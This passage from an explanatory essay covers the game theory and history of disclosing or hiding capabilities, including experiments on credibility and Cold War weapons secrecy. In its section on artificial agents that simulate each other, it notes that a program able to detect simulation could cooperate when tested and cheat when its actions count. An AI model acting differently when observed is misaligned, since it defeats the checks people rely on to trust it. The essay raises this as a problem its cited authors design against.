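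Being believed raises the holder's payoff by 2 in years when it is capable, or 0.4 a year on average. If it values each year at 95% of the one before, its future credibility is worth 7.6. That is more than the 4 it would gain from a false claim this year, so it does better to admit that it has nothing. At 90%, its future credibility is worth only 3.6, so it lies.

This calculation assumes that the rival always discovers a lie. But a rival that believes a false claim holds back, so it never sees the holder fail. If it learns the truth only half the time, the expected loss from lying is 3.8, and even the more patient holder will lie. A reputation therefore requires a listener who can check old claims and keeps checking them after they no longer matter.

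Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models a listener who is unsure of the speaker's motives and can judge them only by what the speaker does. A speaker becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information, which Sobel thinks can explain why people keep up long relationships without binding contracts. The model also describes when a speaker gains by using a good reputation to deceive. The patient holder above tells the truth when a lie would gain it 4, but it will lie in an unusual year when a lie would gain it 20, and its years of honesty will make the rival most inclined to believe it.

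A long record of accurate advice can be less reassuring than it looks. Suppose half of all advisers are friends who always tell the truth, and half are enemies waiting for an important occasion to lie. If every enemy tells the truth about small matters, then after ten accurate tips on small matters the chance that an adviser is a friend is still one half. The record becomes informative only if some enemies lie early. If a third of the remaining enemies lie each time and the listener catches them, five accurate tips raise the chance to 88%.

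A listener can protect itself by comparing what the speaker could gain by lying now with what it passed up by telling the truth before. The listener can also raise the stakes gradually, so that no single lie is worth more to the speaker than its future credibility. Neither precaution helps much with a claim about a uniquely important capability, because no earlier claim resembles it.

Reputation also seems to stop working when both sides know which meeting will be the last. At that meeting the speaker has nothing to lose by lying, so the listener will ignore what it says. The speaker therefore has no reason to protect its reputation at the meeting before that, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. The economist Reinhard Selten found the same problem with a chain store that fights competitors in early towns to deter later ones. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect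 Information*, showed that a little uncertainty about the store's payoffs can restore the strategy. If there is a small chance that the store likes to fight, a store that doesn't can gain by imitating one that does. Similarly, a small chance that a speaker is honest on principle can give a dishonest speaker a reason to tell the truth for a while.

### Disclosing only on certain terms

None of these remedies helps a holder when others would believe its evidence but also use that evidence against it. In the earlier example of a defence that works nine times in ten, a capable holder got −0.8 by demonstrating and 1 by concealing.

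Both sides would gain if the rival could commit to not challenging anyone who demonstrated. A capable holder would then get 3, and the rival would average 1.6 instead of 0.8, because it would stop challenging capable holders by mistake. An ordinary promise would not be enough, because once the rival has seen the demonstration, it can get 1.4 by breaking its promise and 0 by keeping it.

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) analyse agents that can make such bargains. They have in mind artificial agents that can read each other's programs. They build on Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 proposal for the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Tennenholtz let each player submit a program to play for it. A program that cooperates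 with exact copies of itself and otherwise defects is in equilibrium with its copy, because a player that submits anything else gets defection in return.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, agents also have private information, called their types. Each agent submits a commitment that determines how it will act and whether it will disclose its type, depending on what the other agents submit. If everyone submits the agreed commitment, they all disclose their types and carry out the agreed plan. If one agent submits something different, the others tell it nothing and punish it.

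They prove a *folk theorem*, the name game theorists give to results that describe every payoff the players can reach in equilibrium. An outcome is possible in equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

- It is *feasible*, meaning that some joint plan, which may depend on everyone's types and on a shared random signal, produces those payoffs.
- It is *interim individually rational*, meaning that each agent, knowing its own type but not the others', expects at least as much as it would get if the others did their best to punish it.

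The punishment has to work whatever the punished agent's type is, since the other agents may not know it. They must also keep their own types secret from that agent, which might otherwise use the information to lessen the punishment, so their disclosure has to be conditional.

In an earlier theorem by Françoise Forges, agents could make conditional commitments but could not prove their types. Outcomes had to meet a third condition, *incentive compatibility*, which means that no agent would gain by claiming to be another type. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop this condition because an agent has to prove that it is strong to be treated as a strong type.

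### When inspectors see too much

Their main example is a country that could avoid a war by letting inspectors assess its army, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point. We can add this to the earlier dispute over a prize of 100, in which each side loses 10 by fighting and one holder in five is strong. The rival makes the final offer. Without disclosure, it offers 40, and a strong holder fights and gets 70.

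Suppose the weak point is equally likely to be in either of two places. If the rival attacks the right place, it gains 5 and the holder loses 15. If it attacks the wrong place, the rival loses 8. The rival won't attack on a guess, because it would lose 1.5 on average. But if a strong holder admits inspectors, the rival offers it 70 and then attacks the weak point, which leaves the holder with 55. The holder does better by refusing inspection and fighting.

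With conditional disclosure, the holder can write a program that reveals everything only if the rival's program commits to leaving the weak point alone and to paying, for example, 75 to a strong holder and 40 to a weak one.

| Outcome for a strong holder and its rival | Holder | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure, then conflict | 70 | 10 |
| Unconditional disclosure | 55 | 35 |
| Conditional disclosure | 75 | 25 |

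A weak holder still gets 40. The rival averages 53 across both types, up from 50 without disclosure, so the arrangement leaves nobody worse off.

Many other bargains are also equilibria. The one DiGiovanni and Clifton describe would give a strong holder 80 and a weak one 50. The rival would average only 44, but it would still agree if the holder's program would otherwise fight, since fighting everyone is worth 34. The theorem doesn't determine which bargain the agents will reach, and programs that each accept only a different bargain may end up in the conflict they were meant to avoid. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that agents would need to coordinate on a plan or be flexible about which they accept.

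The holder needs all this only because it can't prove its strength without exposing its weak point. An earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), notes that if the inspectors could measure only the army, a strong holder would invite them in, and the usual unravelling would follow. The paper suggests that artificial agents may often be unable to prove their strength without exposing a weakness, for example if an agent could prove something about itself only by sharing all the parameters of its neural network.

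### Programs that simulate each other

Tennenholtz's program is fragile because it defects against any program that differs from it by even one character, including programs that would have cooperated. A program could instead simulate its opponent to predict its move. But if the opponent does the same, each will simulate the other simulating it, and neither will finish.

Two programs that each decide by simulating the other could keep simulating forever. Caspar Oesterheld solved this in 2019 with a program that cooperates outright with some small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright. Each program above it copies that, so both original programs cooperate. If the probability is 1%, the chain is about 100 simulations long on average. Against a program that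 always defects, Oesterheld's program defects 99% of the time.

DiGiovanni and Clifton extend the idea to disclosure. Their program usually simulates the others to check whether they will disclose their types to it and follow the plan, and does both itself only if they do. With a small probability *ε*, it discloses without checking. The programs share a source of random numbers, so copies stop checking at the same depth. Otherwise, a group of three or more programs might never finish, because each simulation would start several others.

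The programs must not be able to detect how deep they are in the chain of simulations, so DiGiovanni and Clifton hide the depth from them. Otherwise, a program could cooperate in a simulation and cheat when its actions counted.

Disclosing without checking makes their program slightly exploitable. They prove that a cheat can gain at most the largest payoff in the game multiplied by (1/(1 − *ε*)² − 1). If the largest payoff is 100 and *ε* is 1%, that limit is about 2. A smaller *ε* lowers the limit but makes the simulations longer.

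This remedy demands far more of the listener than the others do. The listening rival must show its own program to the holder and prove that this code will control its behaviour, whereas a rival that watches a test only has to interpret the result. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and ability to commit that their model assumes.

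An agent that lets another read its program may reveal the secrets the program was supposed to protect. One proposal is for each agent to put a copy of itself in a sealed box, where the copies would inspect each other's code and report only what their commitments allowed. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. Both agents would still have to trust the box, and their copies would have to understand the code they read. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained neural networks could recognise each other's commitments unless their developers had planned for it.

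## What people do in experiments

The arguments for proving a capability, keeping quiet about it or refusing to look all depend on how other people reason. If listeners infer nothing from silence, unravelling stops early. If they believe claims that anyone could make, talk can work where in theory it should fail. Economists test these predictions by having volunteers play the games for money. The experimenters set the payoffs, so they can work out what perfectly rational players would do and compare that with what the volunteers did.

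### Whether people distrust silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unravelling with a game. One player privately learned a number and could either show it or say nothing. The other player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more when the guess was accurate, while the first player earned more when it was high. If unravelling is complete, the guesser takes silence to mean the lowest number.

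Players showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many guessers weren't suspicious enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback on how they had done. The players who withheld numbers seem to have known this. When Jin and colleagues asked them what they expected guessers to do, their expectations were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld.

The four-level example shows how much this kind of trust matters. Suppose some rivals treat silence as uninformative and concede 2.5 to anyone who stays silent. The rest reason correctly about who would stay silent.

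| Share of trusting rivals | Levels that disclose | What silence is worth on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 3 and 4 | 1 |
| 30% | 2, 3 and 4 | 1.45 |
| 80% | 3 and 4 | 2.3 |
| 100% | 3 and 4 | 2.5 |

Holders at level 2 always disclose when fewer than half of the rivals are trusting, and never disclose when more than two thirds are. In between, either pattern can be an equilibrium. Holders at levels 3 and 4 disclose whatever the share of trusting rivals, because they can never earn more than 2.5 by staying silent. So the trust that Jin and colleagues found changes what weak holders should do much more than it does for strong ones.

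Li and Schipper (2020), in *Strategic Reasoning in Persuasion Games*, found more sophisticated behaviour. Their sellers knew the quality of a product, from 1 to 4, and sent the buyer a list of possible qualities that had to include the true one. If the quality was 2, for example, the seller could send "2", "2 or 3", or all four numbers. The buyer then bought between one and four units, and did best when that number matched the quality. Sellers always earned more when the buyer bought more.

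The design lets Li and Schipper count how many steps of reasoning a player's choices require. With only two qualities, 2 and 3, there are three steps:

1. A buyer who receives a message naming a single quality believes it, since sellers can't lie.
2. A seller with quality 3 realises this and says exactly "3".
3. A buyer who hears "2 or 3" realises that a seller with quality 3 would have said so, and buys two units.

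The same chain takes seven steps when there are four qualities. Participants played 30 rounds, with a new partner and a randomly assigned role each time. Some played all 30 with four qualities, while others played 15 with two qualities and then 15 with four.

Most behaviour was consistent with a fairly large number of reasoning steps. Participants unravelled slightly more of the information with two qualities than with four, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is surprising, because four qualities require a much longer chain of reasoning. Participants improved a little with practice, but those who had practised on the easy version had trouble applying what they had learned to the harder one. Those who scored higher on a standard test of abstract reasoning reasoned through slightly more steps in the game.

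The two studies' results may differ because the studies presented silence differently. A buyer who reads "2, 3 or 4" can see that the seller has avoided saying which, and may wonder why, while a guesser who receives nothing has less of a prompt to wonder. Li and Schipper's participants also switched between selling and buying, so many buyers had recently had to decide what to hide. Both explanations are guesses, but they suggest that listeners are most likely to miss the meaning of silence when nothing draws their attention to it.

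*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) cites two field studies in which unravelling also failed outside the laboratory. One examined nutrition labels on food, and the other hygiene grades in restaurants, the textbook illustration of the theory. Customers who reason well may still fail to draw the inference, for example because they don't know that the restaurant has a grade to show.

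### How far people believe claims

Experiments on unsupported claims tend to find that people communicate more than theory predicts. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, varied how closely the speaker's and listener's interests matched, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. According to Fréchette and colleagues, speakers revealed more of the truth, and listeners trusted them more, than the equilibrium predicts.

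Earlier studies had found the same credulity. In a 1999 experiment by Robert Forsythe and colleagues, sellers knew the quality of what they were selling and buyers did not. Theory predicted that nobody would trade, whether or not sellers could talk, because buyers would suspect that anyone willing to sell had something poor. But there was more trade when sellers could talk, partly because buyers were too ready to believe them. Andreas Blume and colleagues also found gullible listeners in 1998.

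But as theory predicted, John Dickhaut and colleagues found in 1995 that speakers conveyed more information when their interests were closer to the listener's. Listeners seem to take the speaker's motives into account, but not enough.

The effect of extra honesty depends on whether it is large enough to change a decision. The experiment by Fréchette and colleagues, described below, included a game close to pure cheap talk. The sender knew the colour of a ball and wanted the receiver to guess red, although two balls in three were blue. A rational receiver who knew how senders behaved would, on average, have put the chance of red at 41% when the ball was red and 30% when it was blue. If the senders' messages had carried no information, both figures would have been 33%.

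These numbers are about what we would see if every sender with a red ball said "red", 72% of senders with a blue ball also said "red", and the other 28% were honest against their own interest. That is much more honesty than theory predicts, but "red" was still more likely to be false than true, so a rational receiver should have kept guessing blue.

At a prior of 0.2, that much honesty wouldn't help the holder either, because a claim deters a rational rival only if at least half of the incapable holders are honest.

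### Promising to hunt stag

Charness used a stag hunt game to test Farrell's view, contrary to Aumann's, that a player's promise to hunt stag is more credible if she has not yet chosen. One player in each pair sent a message about her choice, either before or after making it. Pairs reached the better outcome, in which both hunt stag, far more often when the message came first, as Farrell had expected.

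Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, varied the payoffs. In one game, a player who intended to play safe had no reason to care what the other player did. In another, as in the stag hunt, such a player benefited if the other took the risk. Talk helped players reach the better outcome in both games, but it helped less in the second, which supports Aumann's claim that a motive to mislead weakens an agreement.

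Even a fairly reliable promise may not be reliable enough to act on. In the stag hunt described earlier, Calliope should hunt stag only if she is at least 7/8 sure that Artemis will. If an experimenter found that people kept such promises 80% of the time, he might reasonably describe them as trustworthy. But at that rate Calliope would still do better hunting rabbits, which would get her 7.8 on average, than hunting stag, which would get her 7.2.

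### Claims, proof and commitment in one game

Most experiments test either unsupported claims or verifiable disclosure, and they differ in so many details that they are hard to compare. Fréchette and colleagues tested both in the same game, along with Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory of persuasion. They recruited 384 New York University undergraduates, who each played 25 rounds of one of six versions of the game.

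In every version, a computer draws a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 by guessing its colour correctly. The sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red. Each round has three stages:

1. Before seeing the ball, the sender announces a plan, which sets how often they will send each message for each colour.
2. The sender sees the ball and may secretly change the plan.
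3. The receiver gets a message, without knowing whether it came from the announced plan or the changed one, and guesses.

The versions differ in the chance that the message comes from the announced plan, which is 20%, 80% or 100%. This chance measures the sender's power to commit. The versions also differ in what the sender may say. In the "claims" versions, the sender can send "red", "blue" or a blank message, whatever the true colour is. In the "proof" versions, the sender can send only the true colour or a blank message.

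Theory predicts that commitment has opposite effects under the two rules. Without commitment, a sender who can make claims without proof will always say "red", so the receiver learns nothing. Commitment makes some honesty believable, as it does for Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor. If the sender has to offer proof and can't commit, they will show every red ball, which tells the receiver everything. Commitment lets that sender hide good news, and their best plan is to send a blank message for every red ball and half of the blue ones. A blank message is then equally likely to mean either colour, which is just enough to justify a guess of red. The sender wins two thirds of the time this way, compared with a third of the time by showing every red ball.

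Fréchette and colleagues measured how closely a perfectly rational receiver's guesses could have matched the balls, given how senders behaved. A score of 0 means the messages were useless to such a receiver, and 1 means they revealed everything.

| | 20% commitment | 80% commitment | Full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof: predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Proof: observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
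| Claims: predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Claims: observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

The difference is largest in the first column, where senders could barely commit. Those who had to offer proof revealed nearly everything, while those who could say anything revealed nothing that would have helped a rational receiver decide. This strongly supports the main claim of disclosure theory, that proof can convey information when talk alone doesn't.

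Senders also broke their commitments in the way theory predicts. At 80% commitment, the score in the claims version fell from 0.43 for announced plans to 0.02 for the changes senders made after seeing the ball. In the proof version, it rose from 0.83 to 0.99. Receivers relied on the announced plan when the sender was bound by it and paid it little attention when the sender could usually change it.

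However, commitment had a much smaller effect than predicted, especially when senders had to offer proof. Moving from 20% to full commitment should have halved the score, but reduced it by only 0.13. With full commitment, the rule about proof should have made no difference, but the scores were 0.77 and 0.34.

Fréchette and colleagues attribute most of this gap to *commitment blindness*, meaning that some senders behave under commitment as they would without it. If they have to offer proof, they reveal too much by showing red balls they would do better to hide. If they can make claims, they reveal too little, because they say "red" so often that nobody should believe them. A general dislike of lying can't explain both mistakes. The task may also have been hard to understand. In a separate experiment by Quyen Nguyen, where senders chose from a short list of ready-made plans, a large share chose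 well.

One argument is that an agent should fix its policy before it learns anything, for instance by binding itself never to prove its level. Many people given a similar opportunity in experiments didn't take it, and kept revealing good news as though they had no choice.

### Persuading people who need a margin

Most receivers guessed red once the chance of red passed a threshold. That threshold varied from person to person, while the theoretical threshold is 50% for everyone. As a result, senders would have earned the most by being more informative than they should be in theory.

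A holder that designs its own test should therefore also leave a margin. Suppose the prior is 0.2. Half of all rivals hold back once their estimate reaches 1/3, as they should, but the other half hold back only if they are at least 50% sure. The first row below shows the best test against perfectly rational rivals.

| Share of incapable holders that pass | Rival's estimate after a pass | Rivals that hold back after a pass | Average for all holders |
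|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 | half | 0.4 |
| 25% | 0.5 | all | 0.6 |

The stricter test is better for the holder, even though fewer holders pass it.

### Refusing to look

Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested whether people see the advantage of ignorance. In their game, two players divide 100 points. A makes a demand, and then B does. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each gets what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. If B sees A's demand first, A can ask for 99 and expect a rational B to settle for 1. If B can't see it, the players are in effect choosing at the same time, and an equal split is the obvious solution.

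The 254 participants, recruited at the University of Copenhagen, each played 15 rounds of one of four versions of the game. In the main version, with 72 participants, B chose whether to see A's demand, and A learned of this choice before making the demand. In the second version, B made the same choice but A didn't learn what it was. In the third, B chose only after A had made a demand, and in the fourth, B always saw the demand. Theory predicts that B will refuse to look in the main version and will look in the second and third.

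In the main version, fewer than 40% of the B players refused to look at first, but more than 85% refused by the last rounds. When A couldn't know whether B was looking, B players mostly looked from the start and refused only 18% of the time. They refused 11% of the time when they chose after A had moved.

| | A asks for | B asks for | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B looks, and A knows | 63.3 | 42.8 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
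| B doesn't look, and A knows | 49.6 | 50.2 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| B looks, and A can't tell | 59.9 | 43.6 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| B doesn't look, and A can't tell | 59.9 | 49.0 | 23.8 | 21.4 |

B gained about 15 points from being ignorant when A knew about it, and lost about 12 when A didn't. We would expect this from Schelling's argument about threats that never arrive. The last row is less certain than the others because it comes from only about 60 choices. Participants also chose whether to look, so those who looked may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

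A did no worse when B refused to look at A's demand. When B could see it, A asked for more but often got nothing, because B players rejected demands they found greedy. In the version where B always saw the demand, about 22% of B players asked for too much after A had demanded 65, and 70% did so after A had demanded 80, even though this lost them money. Theory assumes that B players won't give up money this way, so it underestimates how well an informed B will do. It predicts that ignorance is worth at least 49 points to B, more than three times what B gained from it in the experiment.

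### Why learning took so long

*Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen, 2007), an earlier account of the same experiment, suggests that participants arrived believing that information is good. They had to unlearn this belief, which serves people well in most everyday decisions. B players were more likely to refuse to look if refusing had paid well before. Poulsen and Roos found weaker evidence that bad results from looking had the same effect.

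The A players didn't need the same practice. Their demands showed no significant trend over the 15 rounds, and when they knew that B wasn't looking, they asked for exactly 50 about 90% of the time. Responding sensibly to someone else's ignorance seems to be easier than thinking of choosing ignorance oneself. An agent that considers refusing information may therefore worry too much about whether others will understand.

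In more complicated games, people may not learn at all in the time available. Poulsen and Roos compare their results with a duopoly experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2006), in which each firm could set its output early or wait to see what its competitor did. Moving early was the better choice whatever the competitor did, but many participants kept waiting. They may have wanted to know their competitor's output before choosing their own, even if waiting lowered their profits. They also had to work out how profits depended on both outputs, which is harder than seeing how to split 100 points.

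Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, reached a more favourable conclusion about what people understand. They showed pairs of participants two games and asked each participant whether they wanted to learn, for free, which one they would play. Partners saw each other's answers before the game began. The players had common interests in both games in one set-up, conflicting interests in both in another, and one game of each kind in a third.

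To see why not knowing might help in the mixed set-up, suppose the two games are equally likely and only you can find out which one it is. If your partner takes part, you get the following.

| | Game of common interest | Game of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 4 | 2 |
| You cheat | 0 | 3 |

Your partner gets 2 if you cooperate and loses 4 if you cheat. If your partner stays out, you both get 0. If you know which game you are playing, you will cheat in the game of conflict. Your partner would then lose 1 on average by taking part, and so stays out. If you don't know, cooperating earns you 3 on average and cheating only 1.5, so your partner can count on you to cooperate and takes part. You then get 3 on average instead of 0.

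Kandel and colleagues found that participants recognised that turning down information could lead their partner to play more cooperatively. Participants also turned it down in much the way theory predicts for rational players. This is encouraging for the theory because the games rewarded ignorance only in some cases, so a general preference for or against information wouldn't have produced the same pattern.

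### Small stakes, students and stated rules

The stakes in these studies were small. In the Copenhagen experiment, all 100 points were worth about $3.60. Someone who admits to having a blue ball gives up at most $2, and may think a clear conscience is worth that. We can't assume the same of a government or a firm with a great deal to lose. Higher stakes could also make listeners think harder, so it isn't clear whether they would be more or less credulous relative to the amount of lying.

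Students may also reason differently from the professionals who make such decisions. Li and Schipper found that reasoning ability had only a small effect, which suggests that this difference may matter less than expected, at least in a game with clear rules.

The clear rules are a bigger problem, because participants know the payoffs, the odds and every message the other side could have sent. A receiver in the proof version of the urn game knows that a sender with a red ball could have shown it. A rival in real life often doesn't know whether a silent holder has any evidence to show, and may never have thought of the capability. An experimenter who explains every possibility in the instructions can't learn much about people who are unaware of one.

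Laboratories also give people better feedback than most real situations do. After each round, Fréchette and colleagues told both players everything that had happened, and Poulsen and Roos told them both demands and whether B had looked. Outside the laboratory, a rival that holds back because it believed a false claim may never learn that the claim was false. If people need a dozen rounds of full feedback to learn to refuse information, we shouldn't expect them to learn it from a handful of real negotiations, or to do it correctly in a crisis that happens once.

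The comparisons within each experiment are more trustworthy than the percentages. When two versions of a game differ only in whether A can see B's choice, the difference in behaviour must come from what A can see, and there is no special reason to think it would vanish among richer or older players. But the share of people who tell the truth when $2 is at stake is a poor guide to how many would do so when a fortune is at stake.

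### Advice for a holder with a trusting audience

A holder with a strong capability that it can prove safely should usually prove it, even if its rival is less suspicious than theory assumes. In the four-level example, levels 3 and 4 gain by disclosing even when every rival is completely trusting. Holders with weak or middling evidence should reconsider whether to disclose.

Silence is also safer for a capable holder with something to protect. Suppose the prior is 0.4 and capable holders usually demonstrate. A rival that reasons well will then challenge anyone who is silent, but a trusting rival, which infers nothing from silence, will hold back. If the holder thinks its rival is trusting with probability *w*, its expected payoff from silence is 3*w* + (1 − *w*) = 1 + 2*w*. If demonstrating would reduce its payoff by 0.5, to 2.5, it should stay silent only if *w* is above 3/4. If demonstrating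 would reduce its payoff by 1.5, to 1.5, it should stay silent whenever *w* is above 1/4.

At a prior of 0.2, where every rival challenges a silent holder, a capable holder benefits from truthfully claiming to be capable, even though most rivals ought to ignore the claim. If the rival believes it with probability *w*, the holder gets 1 + 2*w* on average instead of 1, and loses nothing if the rival doesn't believe it. Making the claim is better than a demonstration that lowers the payoff by 0.5 only if *w* is above 3/4, which would be rash to assume. But if the holder can see whether the rival is still preparing a challenge, it can make the claim first and demonstrate only if the claim fails. At *w* = 0.4, this gives an average payoff of 2.7, compared with 2.5 for demonstrating straight away.

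An incapable holder gains even more from a trusting rival, but the rival loses by trusting. If both types of holder make the claim and the rival never challenges, the rival gets 0 on average instead of the 0.8 it could have had by challenging. Rivals that discover this will become more suspicious, and the honest holder will then have to demonstrate its ability after all. It should keep its proof ready, particularly if its rivals tell each other who was bluffing.

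## What happened when states revealed or hid weapons

Governments deciding whether to reveal a weapon have far more at stake and far less information than volunteers in an experiment. Their decisions can help show whether the benefits of disclosure outweigh the drawbacks outside the laboratory, although historians rarely know what a rival would otherwise have done.

### Weapons that work only while secret

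Green and Long study what they call *clandestine capabilities*, which, unlike a new tank, may stop working once an enemy understands them. If North Korea learned which flaws in its missiles let the United States disable them, for example, it could repair those flaws.

*Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) argues that states are more likely to reveal a secret military capability if they could replace it and if they doubt that the adversary can counter it. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a way to interfere with Soviet military command systems in the early 1980s, called CANOPY WING. The United States kept it secret because the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. But when Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States released its recordings of their radio traffic to show that Soviet leaders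 were lying. It had other ways of listening, and changing codes and procedures would have been expensive for the Soviet air defence forces, which were slow to change.

A calculation shows why these two conditions matter. Suppose a state has a 2% chance of war each year, and a war would do it 100 units of damage. A secret weapon would reduce that damage to 60. Revealing the weapon would halve the chance of war until the rival learned to counter it. Whether or not it is revealed, the weapon will be obsolete in ten years. On these assumptions, the weapon prevents an average of 0.8 units of damage a year while it is secret, 1.4 a year while the rival knows about it but can't counter it, and none once the rival can.

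| Years the rival needs to counter it | Keep it secret throughout | Reveal it now | Reveal it when that many years remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.8 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 8 | 7 | 11 |
| 8 | 8 | 11.2 | 12.8 |

Revealing the weapon immediately is better than permanent secrecy only if the rival will take about six years or more to counter it. A state with a replacement ready loses less by revealing the weapon. If the rival needs five years to counter it, the state could reveal it now, gain 7, and then rely on a secret replacement for another 4.

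In every row, the state does best by waiting until it is too late for the rival to benefit from a countermeasure. This requires keeping the secret that long and knowing when the weapon will become obsolete, and governments often misjudge both.

Secrecy also has drawbacks that the calculation leaves out. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken 2020) gives the example of the *mitrailleuse*, an early machine gun that France developed in the 1860s. The French kept it so secret that their army had little chance to work out how to use it, and it made little difference in the war with Prussia. Green and Long describe a similar problem in classified American war games, where players have to trust that secret weapons ("magic pixie dust", as one participant called them) exist and will work.

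### Tracking Soviet submarines

Green and Long's main case is the American effort to find Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union relied on these submarines to retaliate if a surprise attack destroyed its other weapons. Being able to find them would let the United States threaten that ability, but it could gain political influence only if Soviet leaders knew it could find them.

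Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so the submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get close enough to the United States. The US Navy listened for them with a network of underwater microphones called SOSUS, which used a layer of the ocean that carries sound for hundreds of miles. SOSUS gave a rough position, and American submarines and aircraft then closed in. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, an earlier article by Green and Long, reports that American submarines sometimes followed their targets for a whole patrol. In 1970 alone, they collided at least three times with the submarines they were following.

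The United States kept its methods secret because it feared the Soviet Union would respond, for instance by making its submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually revealed them, and Green and Long write that the United States then needed years to recover some of what it had lost.

The US Navy was less secretive about its intentions. *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985*, published by the Center for Naval Analyses in 1986, reviewed official and other authoritative statements about Soviet missile submarines (SSBNs). It concluded that a reasonable analyst would have inferred from them that the Navy meant to attack these submarines in a war. The review doesn't show whether Soviet analysts did infer this.

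*The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) describes how new intelligence sources changed the US Navy's plans in the 1980s. American admirals had expected the Soviet navy to attack shipping in the Atlantic, as Germany had done. A few analysts had argued since the late 1960s that it would mainly stay near home and protect its missile submarines in defended waters, or "bastions", and the new sources confirmed this. The sources also showed that Soviet planners had been about as wrong about American strategy as Americans had been about theirs.

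The navy adopted a strategy of threatening the bastions and held aggressive exercises near the Soviet Union. In January 1986, its most senior officer, Admiral James Watkins, published the strategy. Supporters hoped that Soviet leaders would be less willing to start a war if they could not count on keeping their submarine missiles in reserve.

| Channel | What it could reveal | Evidence of a Soviet reaction |
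|---|---|---|
| Spies | that American forces could follow Soviet submarines | countermeasures that reduced American tracking for years |
| Official statements from 1970 | that missile submarines would be targets | none beyond what an analyst could have inferred |
| Exercises and published strategy in the 1980s | that the US Navy would enter Soviet home waters | plans to defend those waters, which began earlier |

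Green and Long conclude in *Conceal or Reveal* that the case confirms their predictions. The case shows that the United States had good reason to fear countermeasures, but the evidence that its later openness deterred anyone is much weaker. One interviewee in CIMSEC's *1980s Maritime Strategy Series* thinks the Soviets knew exactly what the US Navy planned to do and defended the Barents Sea for that reason. But he adds that they probably had good information from spies, and that he knows of no thorough study of Soviet archives that would show whether the threat deterred them. He had feared that the threat would make a crisis more likely to escalate.

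American analysts had identified the Soviet bastions in the 1970s, so the bastions can't have been a response to the US strategy of the 1980s. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, attributes them to longer-range missiles, improved Western tracking and a Soviet preference for defence. The Soviet navy may therefore have been reacting to American capabilities rather than to anything the United States announced.

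The navy may also have been more open later simply because the American advantage was shrinking and it had less to lose by talking about it. A history of anti-submarine warfare hosted by the Federation of American Scientists calls 1960 to 1980 the "happy time" and 1980 to 1990 a period of "acoustic parity".

Military exercises were an unreliable way to send a message. A study by IDA, a research institute that advises the US government, found that the two sides in the Cold War watched each other's nuclear exercises but misunderstood what they showed about the other side's capabilities and intentions.

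### When others can copy the weapon

A rival that learns about a weapon may copy it as well as counter it. David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised this risk of technology spreading in *Correspondence* (2020), an exchange with Green and Long.

If the rival in the earlier calculation needed five years to counter the weapon and could also copy it by then, the cost of a war would rise from 100 to 130. The state would then lose 0.6 a year for the five years left before the weapon became obsolete, so revealing it now would be worth 4 instead of 7. Waiting to reveal it until five years remained would still be worth 11, because the weapon would be obsolete by the time the rival had a copy.

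The objection is serious for weapons that any competent state could build, but less so for submarine tracking. The United States benefited from the narrow routes that Soviet submarines had to take to the Atlantic, and the Soviet Union could not copy that geography. However, a third country might gain more from the technology than the rival does, and a state that thinks only about the rival will overlook this.

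### Showing what a weapon does but not how

Evan Montgomery argues in *Signals of Strength* (2020) that states sometimes have to demonstrate their strength because others can't judge it from the outside. Appearances can favour the weaker side. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships looked more formidable than American ones because they carried their guns, missiles and antennae on deck, while American ships stored better missiles out of sight in the hull.

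Holmes adds that Green and Long should distinguish a weapon from the ability it gives its owner. A state might prove that it can hit ships at a certain distance while hiding the missile's technical details. This partial disclosure works if the rival needs those details to build a good defence.

The United States seems to have revealed its stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, without enabling the Soviet Union to counter them. The F-117 attack aircraft entered service in 1983, but the government did not acknowledge it until November 1988, when officials released a single blurred photograph. The government showed the B-2 stealth bomber to the public the same month. Green and Long report that the United States had also fed Soviet intelligence misleading technical information about stealth. In 1988, the CIA concluded that the Soviet Union's knowledge of stealth had helped it anticipate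 the threat and might have guided its research, but the agency had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth.

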